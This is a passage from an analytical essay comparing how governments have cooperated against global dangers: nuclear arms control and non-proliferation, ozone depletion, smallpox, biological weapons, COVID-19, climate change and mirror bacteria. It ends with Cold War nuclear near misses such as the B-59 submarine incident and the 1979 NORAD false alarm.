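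The argument's two main premises are that rival states with their own armies will sooner or later fight, and that a ban on nuclear weapons wouldn't survive a major war, because the warring countries would know how to build the bomb and would race to do so. If so, banning the weapon isn't enough, and war itself would have to be abolished. Groves accepted much of this reasoning, but he didn't believe anyone could outlaw war, so he wanted to keep the bomb.

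The second premise is strong, because nobody can unlearn how to make a weapon. The first is less certain, because "sooner or later" could mean centuries and the yearly risk may change over that time, though eight decades without a war between the nuclear superpowers don't refute it.

The theologian Reinhold Niebuhr argued in *The Illusion of World Government* (1949) that people can't create a community by writing a constitution, because governments depend on loyalties that already exist, and that fear of destruction wouldn't supply them. The Soviet Union wouldn't let foreigners inspect its uranium mines, so it was not going to give a world government control of its army. Some advocates of world government therefore considered force, though this might have started the war they wanted to prevent. The philosopher Bertrand Russell wanted the United States to threaten the Soviet Union with war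 as part of a plan for world peace, and someone who heard him speak recalled him recommending a nuclear attack.

In *Bounding Power* (2007), the political scientist Daniel Deudney recommends that states restrain each other, much as the branches of a republic do. They can do this by limiting their nuclear arsenals, opening them to inspection and making them slower to use. He thinks nuclear weapons have made it too dangerous to leave rival sovereign states unrestrained. But he thinks a world state with a monopoly on these weapons would be dangerous too, because nobody outside it could resist if it became despotic. His historical model is the early United States, whose members gave up many of the means of fighting each other without creating a powerful central ruler.

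The American states fought a civil war within 75 years of adopting their constitution and ended up with a much stronger central government, which makes that model less reassuring. Deudney's proposal also depends on self-enforcing agreements. Its advantage over world government is that states can start small and stop whenever the next step looks too dangerous. States have mostly done this since 1946, so the record of arms control is a fairly direct test of his idea.

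### Fewer nuclear states than people expected

The UN dissolved its Atomic Energy Commission in 1952, and in 1957 governments set up a much weaker body, the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects civilian nuclear plants but doesn't own them. Signore Galilei's *The failed plan to centralize the world's nukes* (2026) suggests that a monopoly on a dangerous technology may be much less feasible than partial, targeted measures. The history of non-proliferation, the effort to stop more countries from getting the bomb, supports this.

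In March 1963 President Kennedy said that 15, 20 or 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s. Nine have them today. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which opened for signature in 1968, countries without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and to accept inspections. In return they get help with civilian nuclear power, and the five recognized nuclear states promise to negotiate in good faith on disarmament. Nearly every country has joined, but India, Pakistan and Israel never did, and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a bomb three years later. South Africa built six bombs and dismantled them before joining, and Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan sent back the Soviet warheads left on their territory.

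It is uncertain how much of this is due to the treaty, because governments choose whether to join. Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu tried to correct for that choice in *Do Arms Control Treaties Work?* (2016) and still found that members were less likely to start weapons programs, though unrecorded motives may explain some of the difference.

Pressure from the superpowers also contributed. In the 1970s the United States made South Korea and Taiwan stop work on nuclear weapons by threatening to withdraw support they depended on. The political scientist Jacques Hymans offers another explanation in *The Psychology of Nuclear Proliferation* (2006). He thinks few leaders have ever wanted the bomb, because deciding to build one takes an unusual mixture of fear of an enemy and national pride. If he is right, the forecasters were wrong to assume that most countries able to build a bomb would want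 one.

All three explanations may be partly true, and all are hard to reconcile with the view that human minds make failure inevitable. But this success was at a relatively easy task. The United States and the Soviet Union both wanted to keep other countries from getting the bomb, and neither had to give up any of its own weapons. They cooperated on the treaty's text in the middle of the Cold War, as Olson's exception for small groups would predict. For many smaller countries it was an assurance game. Argentina and Brazil, for example, had both worked on technology that could lead to a bomb. By 1991 both had replaced their military rulers with civilians, and that year they founded a joint agency to inspect each other's nuclear plants.

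The treaty can also survive a few failures, because a tenth nuclear state would make the world more dangerous without ending it. Building a bomb takes large plants and scarce material, which gives inspectors and rival governments time to notice. Those governments may then use force instead of relying on the treaty. In June 2025 Israel and the United States bombed nuclear sites in Iran, a treaty member whose enrichment program had worried inspectors for over twenty years.

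### Test bans and the first limits

The superpowers also agreed to some restraints on themselves. In 1963 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. Fallout had turned up in milk and in children's teeth, so voters had a visible reason to care, and other countries could detect a violation from outside the tester's territory. Underground tests were harder to tell from earthquakes, so banning them raised the trade-off of 1946 again, on a smaller scale. The Americans wanted at least seven inspections a year on Soviet soil, and Nikita Khrushchev, who suspected spying, offered no more than three, so the three governments left underground tests out of the ban.

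The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 would ban nuclear tests, including underground ones, but it isn't in force because several countries whose ratification it requires, including the United States and China, haven't ratified it. Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023. Even so, only North Korea openly set off nuclear explosions from 1999 through 2025. In October 2025 President Trump called for the United States to resume testing "on an equal basis" with other countries, though his energy secretary said the tests would not involve nuclear explosions.

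The United States and the Soviet Union could not agree to limit the weapons themselves until each could count the other's. Their combined arsenals grew from fewer than 20 bombs in 1947 to more than 10,000 by 1959. In the 1960s, satellites began to photograph missile silos and submarine yards, so each side could count the other's launchers without sending inspectors. In 1972, the two governments agreed to freeze the number of launchers and limit defenses against missiles. Leaders in the 1970s weren't obviously wiser than those in 1946, but technology had reduced the structural obstacle, though only for things a camera could see from space. Satellites couldn't count the warheads inside a missile, and both sides responded by putting more warheads on each one.

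### Cuts after the Cold War

The number of nuclear warheads in the world peaked at about 70,000 in 1986 and has since fallen to around 12,000. The most important early step was a 1987 treaty under which the United States and the Soviet Union destroyed all their ground-based missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometers. Each country let the other's inspectors into its bases to verify the destruction. Soviet leaders had resisted such inspections since Stalin's time.

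Mikhail Gorbachev's decision to accept it is the best evidence that particular leaders can matter. Lebow uses Gorbachev to show how a careful counterfactual works. A historian can study the other men who might have taken power in 1985, such as Viktor Grishin and Grigory Romanov, and infer from their records what they would have done. George Breslauer and Lebow did this for several possible leaders on both sides and concluded that different strategies could have hastened, delayed or prevented the end of the Cold War.

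Gorbachev also had structural reasons to compromise, since the Soviet economy was struggling to support its military. His rivals would have faced the same pressure, but they might have responded by cutting domestic spending. In 1986 he and Ronald Reagan came close to agreeing in Reykjavik to abolish nuclear weapons, but the talks broke down over Reagan's planned missile defense. Neither man's advisers were ready for such an agreement, and the US Senate might well have rejected it. Still, the leaders of both superpowers had seriously discussed an outcome that most experts considered impossible.

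More than enough warheads remain after the cuts to destroy both countries. Reducing the total from 70,000 to 12,000 saved money and removed some weapons that were easy to steal or misuse, but it didn't reduce the risk of a catastrophic war by the same proportion.

### After New START

The last treaty limiting the two largest arsenals, New START, took effect in 2011. It held the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed long-range warheads each and allowed up to 18 inspections a year. Inspections stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed, and Russia suspended its participation in 2023, during its war in Ukraine. In September 2025 Vladimir Putin offered to keep to the limits for another year if the United States did the same. Donald Trump called this a good idea, but when the treaty expired on February 5, 2026, he said he wanted a new, modernized treaty. Within a week Russia's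 foreign minister, Sergei Lavrov, said Russia would stay within the old limits as long as the United States did.

Such informal restraint has worked before. After the 1972 freeze expired in 1977, both sides kept to it without a treaty in force. They could verify most of that freeze by satellite, but the 1,550 limit applies to warheads, and both countries have spare ones in storage that they could load onto existing missiles. If violations are harder to see, each side has to rely more on trust, and the two countries now have very little trust in each other.

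Trump also wants China in any new agreement. China has far fewer warheads than the United States or Russia but is building them quickly, and it has refused to negotiate limits while it is so far behind. Adding a third country can make a deal impossible even if everyone is calm and well informed. Suppose the United States wants as many warheads as Russia and China combined, and Russia wants as many as the United States. Both demands can be met only if China has none. Otherwise, at least one government would have to accept fewer warheads than it thinks safe, or stop measuring safety by comparing totals. The conflict between these demands is structural, but comparing totals is partly a habit of thought, because a country that can destroy any attacker after being attacked gains little from matching its rivals warhead for warhead.

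The lapse of limits on American and Russian nuclear weapons also strains the Non-Proliferation Treaty, whose members without nuclear weapons accepted an unequal arrangement partly in return for the promise of disarmament. In 2017, 122 countries voted to adopt a treaty banning nuclear weapons, but no nuclear state has joined it. Members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty normally meet every five years to review it and try to agree on a final document by consensus. In 2015 the United States, Britain and Canada rejected a draft over plans for a conference on a Middle East without weapons of mass destruction. In 2022 Russia alone blocked the document because of passages about the Ukrainian nuclear power station that its troops had seized.

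The 2026 conference opened in New York on April 27, less than three months after New START expired, and followed the same practice of deciding by consensus. The conferences' final documents are a poor measure of how well the treaty is working. A single objection among some 190 members is enough to block a document, and adopting one may not mean much either. In 2010 the members agreed on a plan with 64 actions, but the nuclear states then carried out few of those that concerned disarmament. A better measure is whether members without nuclear weapons still accept inspections and whether any of them starts to build a bomb.

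## Ozone, smallpox, biological weapons, pandemics and climate compared

Nuclear weapons are an unusually hard case, because a government that gives them up may be unable to defend itself against one that keeps them. Since the 1950s, governments have also tried to cooperate against other global dangers, with results ranging from the eradication of smallpox to a ban on biological weapons that one of its main sponsors broke on a vast scale. Human minds were much the same throughout, so the differences in outcome must come from the dangers themselves, the institutions or luck.

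The table compares six cases on features that the models and experiments suggest should matter. Decisive actors are those whose refusal could defeat the effort. Mirror bacteria, which nobody has made, would be built from mirror images of the molecules in ordinary bacteria.

| | Ozone loss | Smallpox | Biological weapons | COVID-19 | Climate change | Mirror bacteria |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
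| Decisive actors | A few countries and chemical firms | Two superpowers and about 30 countries with the disease | A few states at first, many laboratories now | Nearly every government for containment, a few firms for vaccines | About six large emitters, with countless firms and consumers | A small number of laboratories |
| Cost of acting | Low | Very low | Low | Very high for containment | High | Very low |
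| Substitutes | Available within years | A good vaccine already existed | Other weapons | None before vaccines | Cheap for electricity, less so elsewhere | Other ways to make useful mirror molecules |
| Ease of verification | Fairly easy | Easy | Very hard | Hard | Fairly easy for fossil fuels | Easy now, probably hard later |
| Visible feedback | Within years | Within weeks | Only after a leak or attack | Within weeks | Over decades | None |
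| Opposing interests | Strong, then weak | Weak | Strong but secret | Strong | Very strong | Weak |

These entries are rough judgments, and six cases are far too few to separate the effects of six features statistically. Changes within one case are often more informative because many other features stay the same.

### The ozone layer

In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which manufacturers used in spray cans, refrigerators and foam, would drift into the stratosphere and release chlorine, which destroys ozone. Ozone shields the Earth from ultraviolet light that causes skin cancer and damages crops. Chemical companies called the theory speculative. The United States still banned most CFC sprays in 1978, which was easy because other propellants were cheap and many shoppers had already switched. But nobody had a good replacement for the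 CFCs in refrigerators. DuPont, which made about a quarter of the world's supply, largely stopped looking for one around 1980, when further regulation seemed unlikely.

In May 1985 three British scientists reported that ozone over Antarctica had been falling sharply every spring. The next year DuPont publicly supported international limits on CFCs. It thought it could have substitutes ready in about five years, but they would cost more, so few customers would buy them unless governments restricted CFCs. The company also had reason to worry that Congress would regulate American producers while European ones remained unregulated.

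Governments adopted the Montreal Protocol in September 1987, before scientists had settled what was causing the ozone hole, and promised to halve their use of CFCs by 1999. Research flights over Antarctica that month produced strong evidence that CFCs were causing it, and in March 1988 DuPont promised to stop making them. In 1990 governments agreed on a complete phase-out, and two years later they brought the deadline for richer countries forward to 1996.

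The US Environmental Protection Agency estimated in 1988 that the protocol would cost the United States $21 billion and bring it about $3.6 trillion in benefits, mostly by preventing deaths from skin cancer over more than a century. If the country had made the same cuts alone, its benefits would still have been about $1.4 trillion, or 65 times the cost. These long-range figures are very uncertain, but that ratio would have to be 65 times too high before acting alone stopped being worthwhile. Like the large member in Olson's small groups, the United States had reason to act whatever other countries did.

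Other countries could still have free ridden, or attracted companies that wanted to keep making CFCs. Treaty members therefore agreed not to trade in CFCs, and later in some products containing them, with countries that stayed out. Suppose a country saves 5 units by staying out but loses 1 unit in trade for each member. It is better off outside when the treaty has fewer than five members and inside when it has more than five. In *Environment and Statecraft* (2003), Barrett argued that the trade restrictions changed countries' incentives in this way. The restrictions were also credible, because members benefited from keeping production from moving abroad.

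Poorer countries had contributed little to the problem and wanted affordable refrigerators. The protocol gave them ten extra years to comply, and in 1990 richer members created a fund to cover the additional costs. China and India, which had stayed out, joined within two years. Every country has since ratified the protocol, according to the World Meteorological Organization's news release *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend*.

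The fund still depends on what rich countries will pay. Ozone Secretariat's *OEWG48* (2026) reports an estimated need of $1.2 to 1.7 billion for 2027 to 2029, and KT Press' *Kigali Climate Protocol Faces $1.7 Billion Funding Challenge and Unexplained Industrial Emissions* (2026) reports a record $965 million for the previous three years. In November 2026 members agreed on $695 million, according to VietnamPlus' *Ozone protection cuts Vietnam’s emissions by 260 million tonnes of CO2* (2026). This is a 28 percent cut and covers about half of the estimated need, unless the $695 million is an error for $965 million with the digits transposed.

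Scientists can check compliance by sampling the air. In 2018 they reported that emissions of one CFC had been rising since 2012, although countries claimed to have stopped making it. The next year another team traced roughly half of the increase to eastern China. The Chinese government cracked down on illegal production, and emissions soon fell.

A legal loophole has been harder to close. Governments exempted CFCs and related chemicals that factories use as raw materials, because they assumed that only 0.5 percent would leak and that this use would decline. Reimann, Western and colleagues (2026) put the leakage at about 3.6 percent and found that the use is growing. They estimate that the leaks could delay the ozone layer's recovery at middle latitudes by about seven years. Earth Negotiations Bulletin (2025) reported that delegates postponed a decision on the problem in November 2025.

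The 2022 scientific assessment projected that ozone would return to its 1980 level by 2066 over the Antarctic, 2045 over the Arctic and 2040 elsewhere. The full version of the next assessment is due at the end of 2026, according to NOAA's *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (2026). Recovery is too slow to judge from a single year. The Pulse of NH's *Ozone hole in 2026 is largest in a decade* (2026) reports that unusual winds enlarged the 2026 hole to 10.5 million square miles, but that it would have been 1 to 2 million square miles larger if chlorine and bromine had stayed at their 2000 levels. US government scientists still expect the hole to recover by the 2070s.

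### Smallpox

Smallpox killed roughly 300 million people in the twentieth century, and its severe form killed about three in ten of those who caught it. In 1958 Viktor Zhdanov, the Soviet deputy health minister, proposed that the World Health Organization (WHO) eradicate it. WHO's member states agreed in 1959 but gave the program only about $100,000 a year from the regular budget. In 1966 they narrowly approved $2.4 million a year for a more serious attempt, led by the American epidemiologist Donald Henderson.

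The superpowers worked together to eradicate smallpox despite the Cold War. The Soviet Union eventually donated more than 1.4 billion doses of vaccine, while the United States contributed money, vaccine and many of the specialists. Both gained prestige in poorer countries without having to give up anything that protected them from each other.

The original plan for eradicating smallpox was to vaccinate at least 80 percent of the population wherever the disease persisted. In India, this would have left more than 100 million people unprotected. In December 1966 William Foege, an American doctor in eastern Nigeria, had too little vaccine for mass vaccination, so he and his colleagues found each outbreak quickly and vaccinated the people around it. Within about six months the disease had disappeared from the region, although less than half the population had received the vaccine.

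If each patient would otherwise infect five others, health workers have to prevent more than four of those five infections for an outbreak to shrink. Mass vaccination does this by immunizing over 80 percent of the population, while containment can do it by immunizing the few dozen people most likely to meet each patient. Smallpox was unusually well suited to containment because patients had an obvious rash and rarely spread the virus before they were ill, and because people could not catch it from animals.

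India had about 188,000 smallpox cases in 1974. After health workers searched more than 100 million homes, the last case there appeared in May 1975. The world's last natural case was in Somalia in October 1977, and WHO declared the disease eradicated in 1980. The campaign of 1967 to 1979 cost about $300 million, of which the affected countries paid roughly two thirds. The United States had been spending about $150 million a year to protect itself from smallpox, so two years of its savings from eradication would have covered the whole campaign.

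Eradicating smallpox required the cooperation of every affected country as well as money. Health workers also had to get through wars and work with governments that hid cases. A much more expensive campaign against malaria, run through the same organization in the same period, never came close to worldwide eradication. Malaria spreads through mosquitoes, and no good vaccine existed. Smallpox eradication therefore succeeded in large part because of the disease's biology, though the years wasted before 1967 show that favorable biology wasn't enough by itself.

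### Biological weapons

President Nixon ended the American biological weapons program in November 1969, without waiting for the Soviet Union to do the same. The United States already had nuclear weapons, and biological ones were unreliable in battle and cheap enough for poorer countries to copy. The Biological Weapons Convention, which bans countries from developing, producing or stockpiling these weapons, opened for signature in 1972 and now has nearly 190 members.

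The Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectors. A member that suspects another of cheating can complain to the UN Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can veto action. The Soviet Union was one of the convention's three official sponsors, yet soon after signing, it created Biopreparat, a supposedly civilian organization that secretly developed biological weapons. The whole Soviet program eventually employed tens of thousands of people.

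In April 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Officials blamed contaminated meat, and outside experts argued about the cause until the Russian president, Boris Yeltsin, admitted in 1992 that the military was responsible. Ken Alibek, a former deputy head of Biopreparat, later wrote that the Soviet Union, which had supplied most of the vaccine for eradicating smallpox, had kept tons of the virus for use as a weapon. He also recalled believing that the Americans had their own secret program. They did not, but without inspections they had no good way to prove it.

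Inspecting for biological weapons would be difficult because the same equipment can produce vaccines and weapons, and a small vial is enough to start a new culture. In 2001 the United States rejected a draft inspection protocol after six years of negotiations, arguing that inspectors would miss cheats while exposing trade secrets and defense research. The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, has inspectors, who had confirmed by 2023 that every stockpile declared by members was destroyed. Inspections didn't stop all cheating, since Syria kept some of its chemical weapons secret, but they let honest members prove that they had kept their promises.

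The Lowy Institute's *Existential risk is a whole-of-society challenge* quotes a description of the Biological Weapons Convention as having four employees and a budget of $1.4 million, less than that of an average McDonald's restaurant. Governments could easily afford a hundred times as much, so cost can't explain why they haven't created an inspectorate. The obstacles are secrecy and the difficulty of checking compliance, which make this case more like nuclear weapons in 1946 than like ozone.

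### COVID-19 and the Pandemic Agreement

WHO learned of a cluster of pneumonia cases in Wuhan, China, on December 31, 2019. Chinese scientists published the genome of the new virus on January 11, 2020, and the government confirmed on January 20 that the virus spread between people. Four days later, doctors reported in the *Lancet* that 6 of the first 41 patients had died. When WHO declared an international emergency on January 30, fewer than 100 people outside China had tested positive.

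Governments still didn't know how often people without symptoms spread the virus, but they knew enough to prepare hospitals, buy equipment and expand testing. Most waited, and an independent panel commissioned by WHO later called February a lost month. When governments did act, they often acted against each other. By April, about 80 countries and territories had restricted exports of masks, medicines or other supplies.

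Some governments did much better than others. South Korea had mishandled an outbreak of another coronavirus disease, MERS, in 2015 and then changed its laws so that companies could sell new tests quickly in an emergency. By late February 2020 it was testing thousands of people a day, while the United States was struggling with a faulty test. This suggests that officials can learn from a smaller outbreak, but only if it comes before the larger one and is survivable.

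Barrett's *Why Cooperate?* (2007) distinguishes several kinds of global public good. Some, such as eradicating a disease, depend on the country that does least, while others need only one successful effort. Stopping the spread of COVID-19 was close to the first kind, because any country with an uncontrolled outbreak could reinfect the rest. Inventing a vaccine was the second kind, so rivalry between companies and countries did little harm and probably helped.

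The first person in an American Covid-19 vaccine trial got an injection on March 16, 2020, and Britain authorized a vaccine on December 2, less than eleven months after scientists published the virus's genome. The fastest new vaccine before that, for mumps, had taken about four years to develop. Researchers had already studied related coronaviruses, and governments promised to buy vaccines before anyone knew whether they would work, so companies could build factories while the trials were running. Oliver Watson and colleagues estimated in 2022 that vaccines prevented nearly 20 million deaths in their first year of use.

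Sharing the vaccines went much worse. COVAX, an international purchasing scheme, aimed to deliver two billion doses by the end of 2021 but delivered its first billion only in mid-January 2022, largely because richer countries had bought most of the early supply. The benefits of coordination were large here too, but a government that sent doses abroad had to explain itself to voters still waiting for theirs.

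In May 2025 WHO's member states adopted the Pandemic Agreement, which aims to improve prevention and make the response to pandemics fairer. Countries can't sign or ratify it until they finish an annex on sharing dangerous pathogens and the vaccines, tests and treatments that come from studying them (Africa Global Village, *WHO Member States agree to extend negotiations on Pathogen Access and Benefit*, 2026). They didn't finish it in time for the May 2026 assembly. The September talks brought some convergence but no consensus (Ramakrishnan, *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations*, 2026). In November negotiators said they were still committed to finishing by May 2027 (WHO, *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex*, 2026).

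The dispute is partly about trust. Richer countries want researchers and companies to be able to use genetic sequences anonymously. Hindustan Times' *No consensus among WHO member states on pathogen Access and Benefit Sharing* reports the objection that poorer countries would then hand over data with no guarantee of receiving the resulting vaccines. Poorer countries have to share the data at the start of an outbreak, but the vaccines come months later, when rich countries will be most tempted to keep them. After their experience with COVAX, poorer countries have good reason to want an enforceable contract.

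### Climate change

Under the Paris Agreement of 2015, each country chooses its own target for greenhouse gas emissions and faces no penalty for missing it. When governments adopted it, the Climate Action Tracker, a research group, projected that existing policies would lead to about 3.6°C of warming by 2100. By late 2025 its projection was about 2.6°C. A degree less warming would prevent a great deal of suffering, but the agreement didn't cause all of the improvement.

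Much of the improvement comes from cheaper technology, especially solar power, whose cost fell by about 90 percent in a little over a decade. Some of the policies that helped lower the cost predate the Paris Agreement, such as the German law of 2000 that guaranteed solar producers a high price. Goksin Kavlak, James McNerney and Jessika Trancik estimated in 2018 that policies to expand the market caused about 60 percent of the fall in the cost of solar modules between 1980 and 2012. The agreement may have helped by making companies expect more such policies, but nobody can measure that effect precisely.

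Progress since then has been slow. Mail & Guardian's *UN warns world will exceed 1.5°C global warming target* (2026) summarizes the UN Environment Programme's latest annual report. The report projects 2.8°C of warming under current policies, 2.6°C if countries keep their latest pledges, and 2.1°C if they also meet their net-zero targets. Emissions would have to fall 45 percent below their 2025 level by 2035 to keep the temporary overshoot of 1.5°C as small as possible, but the pledges would cut them by only 11 to 15 percent.

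Mail & Guardian's *Off target* (2025) reported that a year earlier the same agency had projected 2.3 to 2.5°C if countries kept their pledges. NDTV's *World On Track For 2.6 Degrees Celsius Warming This Century* (2026) attributes the worse outlook to the United States' withdrawal from the Paris Agreement and to upward revisions of past emissions. Leaving the agreement doesn't expose a country to trade restrictions, unlike leaving the Montreal Protocol. In 2026 the European Union began charging for the carbon emitted in making some imports, which gives exporters a similar incentive to cut emissions, on a smaller scale, whether or not their governments belong to the agreement.

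Cutting emissions is also far more expensive than replacing CFCs. In 2022 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change estimated that limiting warming to 2°C would make the world economy 1.3 to 2.7 percent smaller in 2050 than it would otherwise be, without counting the damage avoided. That is trillions of dollars a year. Fossil fuels still provide about 80 percent of the world's energy, and oil companies and oil-exporting states can't switch to a substitute as easily as DuPont could, because much of their wealth is the fuel itself.

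Governments did better with hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), powerful greenhouse gases that don't harm ozone and had replaced CFCs in many cooling systems. In 2016 they extended the Montreal Protocol to cover HFCs. The Ozone Secretariat's *Kigali Amendment* (2026) reports that HFC production and consumption peaked in 2023 and fell in 2024, whereas carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels were still rising slightly in 2025. Mostly the same governments adopted the HFC amendment and the Paris Agreement within a year of each other, so a difference in foresight is a poor explanation for the different results. HFCs had fewer producers and better substitutes, and they came under an agreement that already had a fund and trade rules. The comparison can't show how much each advantage mattered, but it suggests that a working institution can sometimes take on a related problem. However, KT Press notes that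 reported emissions of one HFC don't match estimates based on atmospheric measurements.

### Mirror bacteria

Many molecules in living things come in left-handed and right-handed forms, and all known life uses the same form of each main type. In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in *Confronting risks of mirror life* that mirror bacteria, made from the opposite forms, might evade the immune systems of people, animals and plants. Viruses and other natural enemies of ordinary bacteria might also be unable to attack them. If mirror bacteria could find enough nutrients to grow in the wild, they might cause lethal infections across much of the living world.

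Nobody could make such an organism yet, and the scientists thought it was at least a decade away. They still recommended that nobody try, and that funders not support attempts, unless strong evidence showed it would be safe. The biologist Kate Adamala, the article's first author, had been working toward a mirror cell and gave it up. Scientists have since held international meetings on where research should stop. The answer is not obvious, because mirror molecules could make useful drugs, since the body breaks them down slowly, but some of the tools for producing them would also help someone build a mirror cell.

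The response to mirror life is the clearest case here of people acting before anyone was harmed, and it is hard to reconcile with the claim that humans can learn only from repeated disasters. So far, it fits well with Nielsen's (2024) argument in *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?* that a sufficiently strong case for an existential risk will probably change people's behavior in ways that avert it.

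But the restraint has required almost no sacrifice from anyone. Few scientists had built careers on mirror cells, no company depended on them, and researchers can make small mirror molecules without any living organism. The unilateralist's curse will become a more serious problem once better technology lets many more laboratories make mirror bacteria.

### Whether success depended on low costs

Pessimists can read these cases as evidence that governments cooperate only when it costs them little. The clear successes cost little compared with their benefits, and the United States would have gained even if it had paid for the smallpox campaign or cut CFCs alone. Governments made much less progress on climate change, where the costs are high and powerful industries lose. On this reading, cooperation over ozone is weak evidence that governments would cooperate on harder problems.

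Low cost doesn't explain everything, however, since an inspectorate for biological weapons would be cheap and governments still haven't created one. During the COVID-19 pandemic, governments shut down much of their economies within weeks, and by late 2021 the International Monetary Fund counted about $17 trillion in spending, loans and tax relief. They accepted these costs once voters could see people dying nearby and their own citizens would benefit. A more accurate pessimistic claim is that governments seldom pay much for benefits that are distant, uncertain or go mostly to foreigners.

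Optimists reply that institutions and policies helped make these solutions cheap. DuPont cut back its search for CFC substitutes when it expected no regulation and resumed it when limits looked likely, so a 1980 estimate of the cost of replacing CFCs would have been too high. Guaranteed prices helped make solar power cheap. In the smallpox campaign, containment reduced the number of people health workers had to vaccinate, and a new forked needle let them vaccinate about four times as many people with each vial. Governments that refuse to act because a problem looks expensive may therefore never learn how cheaply they could have solved it.

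The optimists seem right that policy can make a danger easier to address, but chemistry and biology limit how much. Researchers had identified promising substitutes for CFCs in the 1970s, and regulation gave companies a reason to develop them. The malaria campaign also had money and political support, but malaria proved too hard to eradicate. Arms control has a further difficulty, since research can't produce a substitute for being stronger than a rival. Research can make cheating easier to detect, as satellites did for missiles, but nothing similar exists yet for biological weapons.

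Institutions lowered the costs of dealing with ozone depletion and climate change, but they needed years to do it. The Montreal Protocol came thirteen years after Molina and Rowland's paper, and the solar subsidies began decades after scientists first warned about global warming. A danger that developed faster might not leave institutions enough time.

### From ordinary disasters to extinction

Most of these dangers would probably not have caused human extinction. People lived with smallpox for thousands of years, and COVID-19 killed around 1 percent or less of those it infected in most countries. Paul Newman and colleagues estimated in 2009 that two thirds of the ozone layer would have disappeared by 2065 if CFC production had kept growing. Governments would probably have stopped it before then as the damage became obvious. The Lowy Institute notes that it is uncertain whether climate change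 is an existential risk. Only mirror bacteria and the worst biological weapons seem like plausible direct causes of extinction, and they are also the cases with the least evidence that restraint will last.

The successes are weaker evidence that humanity could have coordinated on existential risks because the people involved, like Ostrom's villagers, survived their mistakes and could try again. The smallpox program produced disappointing results for nearly a decade before it improved. The first version of the Montreal Protocol was too weak to let the ozone layer recover, and negotiators strengthened it several times as the evidence and the substitutes for ozone-depleting chemicals improved.

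The cases also differ in how much cheating is tolerable. Members of the Montreal Protocol have eliminated about 99 percent of the chemicals it controls, and illegal production in China delayed the ozone layer's recovery only slightly. But if 99 percent of capable laboratories refrained from making mirror bacteria, the remaining 1 percent might still cause a catastrophe. Smallpox eradication had to be complete, because a single surviving chain of infection could have restarted the disease, and it is the only one of these cases in which governments succeeded completely. It helped that any country could finish late and that each country's success was easy to confirm.

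The eradication of smallpox may also be less permanent than it seemed in 1980. The United States and Russia each keep samples of the virus, and in 2018 Canadian scientists described how they had built its extinct relative, horsepox, from mail-order DNA for about $100,000. Keeping smallpox eradicated now depends partly on whether companies that sell DNA check what their customers order.

Inferring too much from the failures is equally risky. A government that neglects a moderate harm might respond more seriously to a credible threat of extinction. Many of the benefits of cutting emissions go to foreigners and later generations, whereas an engineered pandemic could kill a president's own family within months. The response to COVID-19 partly supports this, since governments acted forcefully when they felt threatened. But most acted only after the virus was spreading in their own countries, which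 would be too late for a danger that people can only stop in advance.

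## Near misses and what survival so far shows

No country has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, so nobody can count failures to judge how well people prevent nuclear war. But there have been near misses that could have led to catastrophe. Some researchers think these show that safeguards work, and others think they show that humanity has been lucky. The details matter because popular accounts often go beyond the evidence.

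### Three Cold War near misses

On October 1, 1962, four Soviet submarines left for Cuba, each carrying one nuclear torpedo. American warships found one of them, B-59, and dropped small explosive charges as a signal to surface. Washington had sent Moscow an explanation of these signals, but it apparently never reached the crew. On the night of October 27, B-59 had to come up to charge its batteries. Vasily Arkhipov, the submarine brigade's chief of staff, was on board and later said that American planes flew 20 to 30 meters above the conning tower, shone searchlights at the men on it and fired over 300 shells past them. The captain, Valentin Savitsky, was too dazzled to understand what was happening.

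National Security Archive (2022) published Arkhipov's account and what Ryurik Ketov, who commanded another of the submarines, told one of its researchers. According to Ketov, the captain, Savitsky, thought war had begun, ordered an urgent dive and called for the nuclear torpedo. But a signaling officer was blocking the narrow stairway, and Arkhipov, who could see that the Americans were signaling, not attacking, called Savitsky back and calmed him down. The order never reached the officer in charge of the torpedo.

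Ketov wasn't on B-59, though. Vadim Orlov, who was, gives a different version in Mozgovoi's *The Cuban Samba of the Quartet of Foxtrots* (2002). He recalled Savitsky shouting that they would die but sink the Americans, then controlling his anger, consulting Arkhipov and the political officer, and deciding to surface. Ketov places the outburst after the submarine had surfaced. Neither man witnessed the exchange on the conning tower, and Arkhipov played down both the danger and his own part in averting it.

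Lawrence Journal-World's *Papers* quotes the archive's director as saying in 2002 that "a guy named Arkhipov saved the world". He may be right, but even if Savitsky gave the order, someone would still have had to pass it on, fire the torpedo and hit a ship. President Kennedy would then have had to respond in a way that led to full nuclear war.

In the second near miss, on November 9, 1979, computer screens at NORAD, the American and Canadian command that watches for missile attacks, showed a massive Soviet attack. Missile crews went on the highest alert and bomber crews boarded their planes. Ten fighters took off, as did the plane from which the president would command a nuclear war, though he was not aboard. The Union of Concerned Scientists reports that leaders decided against retaliation six minutes later, when satellites showed no missiles.

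Newspapers reported that someone had loaded a training tape by mistake. *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (National Security Archive, 2012) says that attack-simulation software used to test the computers had somehow got into the live warning display, and that NORAD couldn't reproduce the failure. In June 1980 NORAD's computers raised two more false alarms by replacing some zeros with twos and reporting 2 and then 200 missiles from submarines. The Pentagon blamed a 46-cent chip, but Defense Secretary Harold Brown told President Carter that the suspected chip hadn't failed again in tests.

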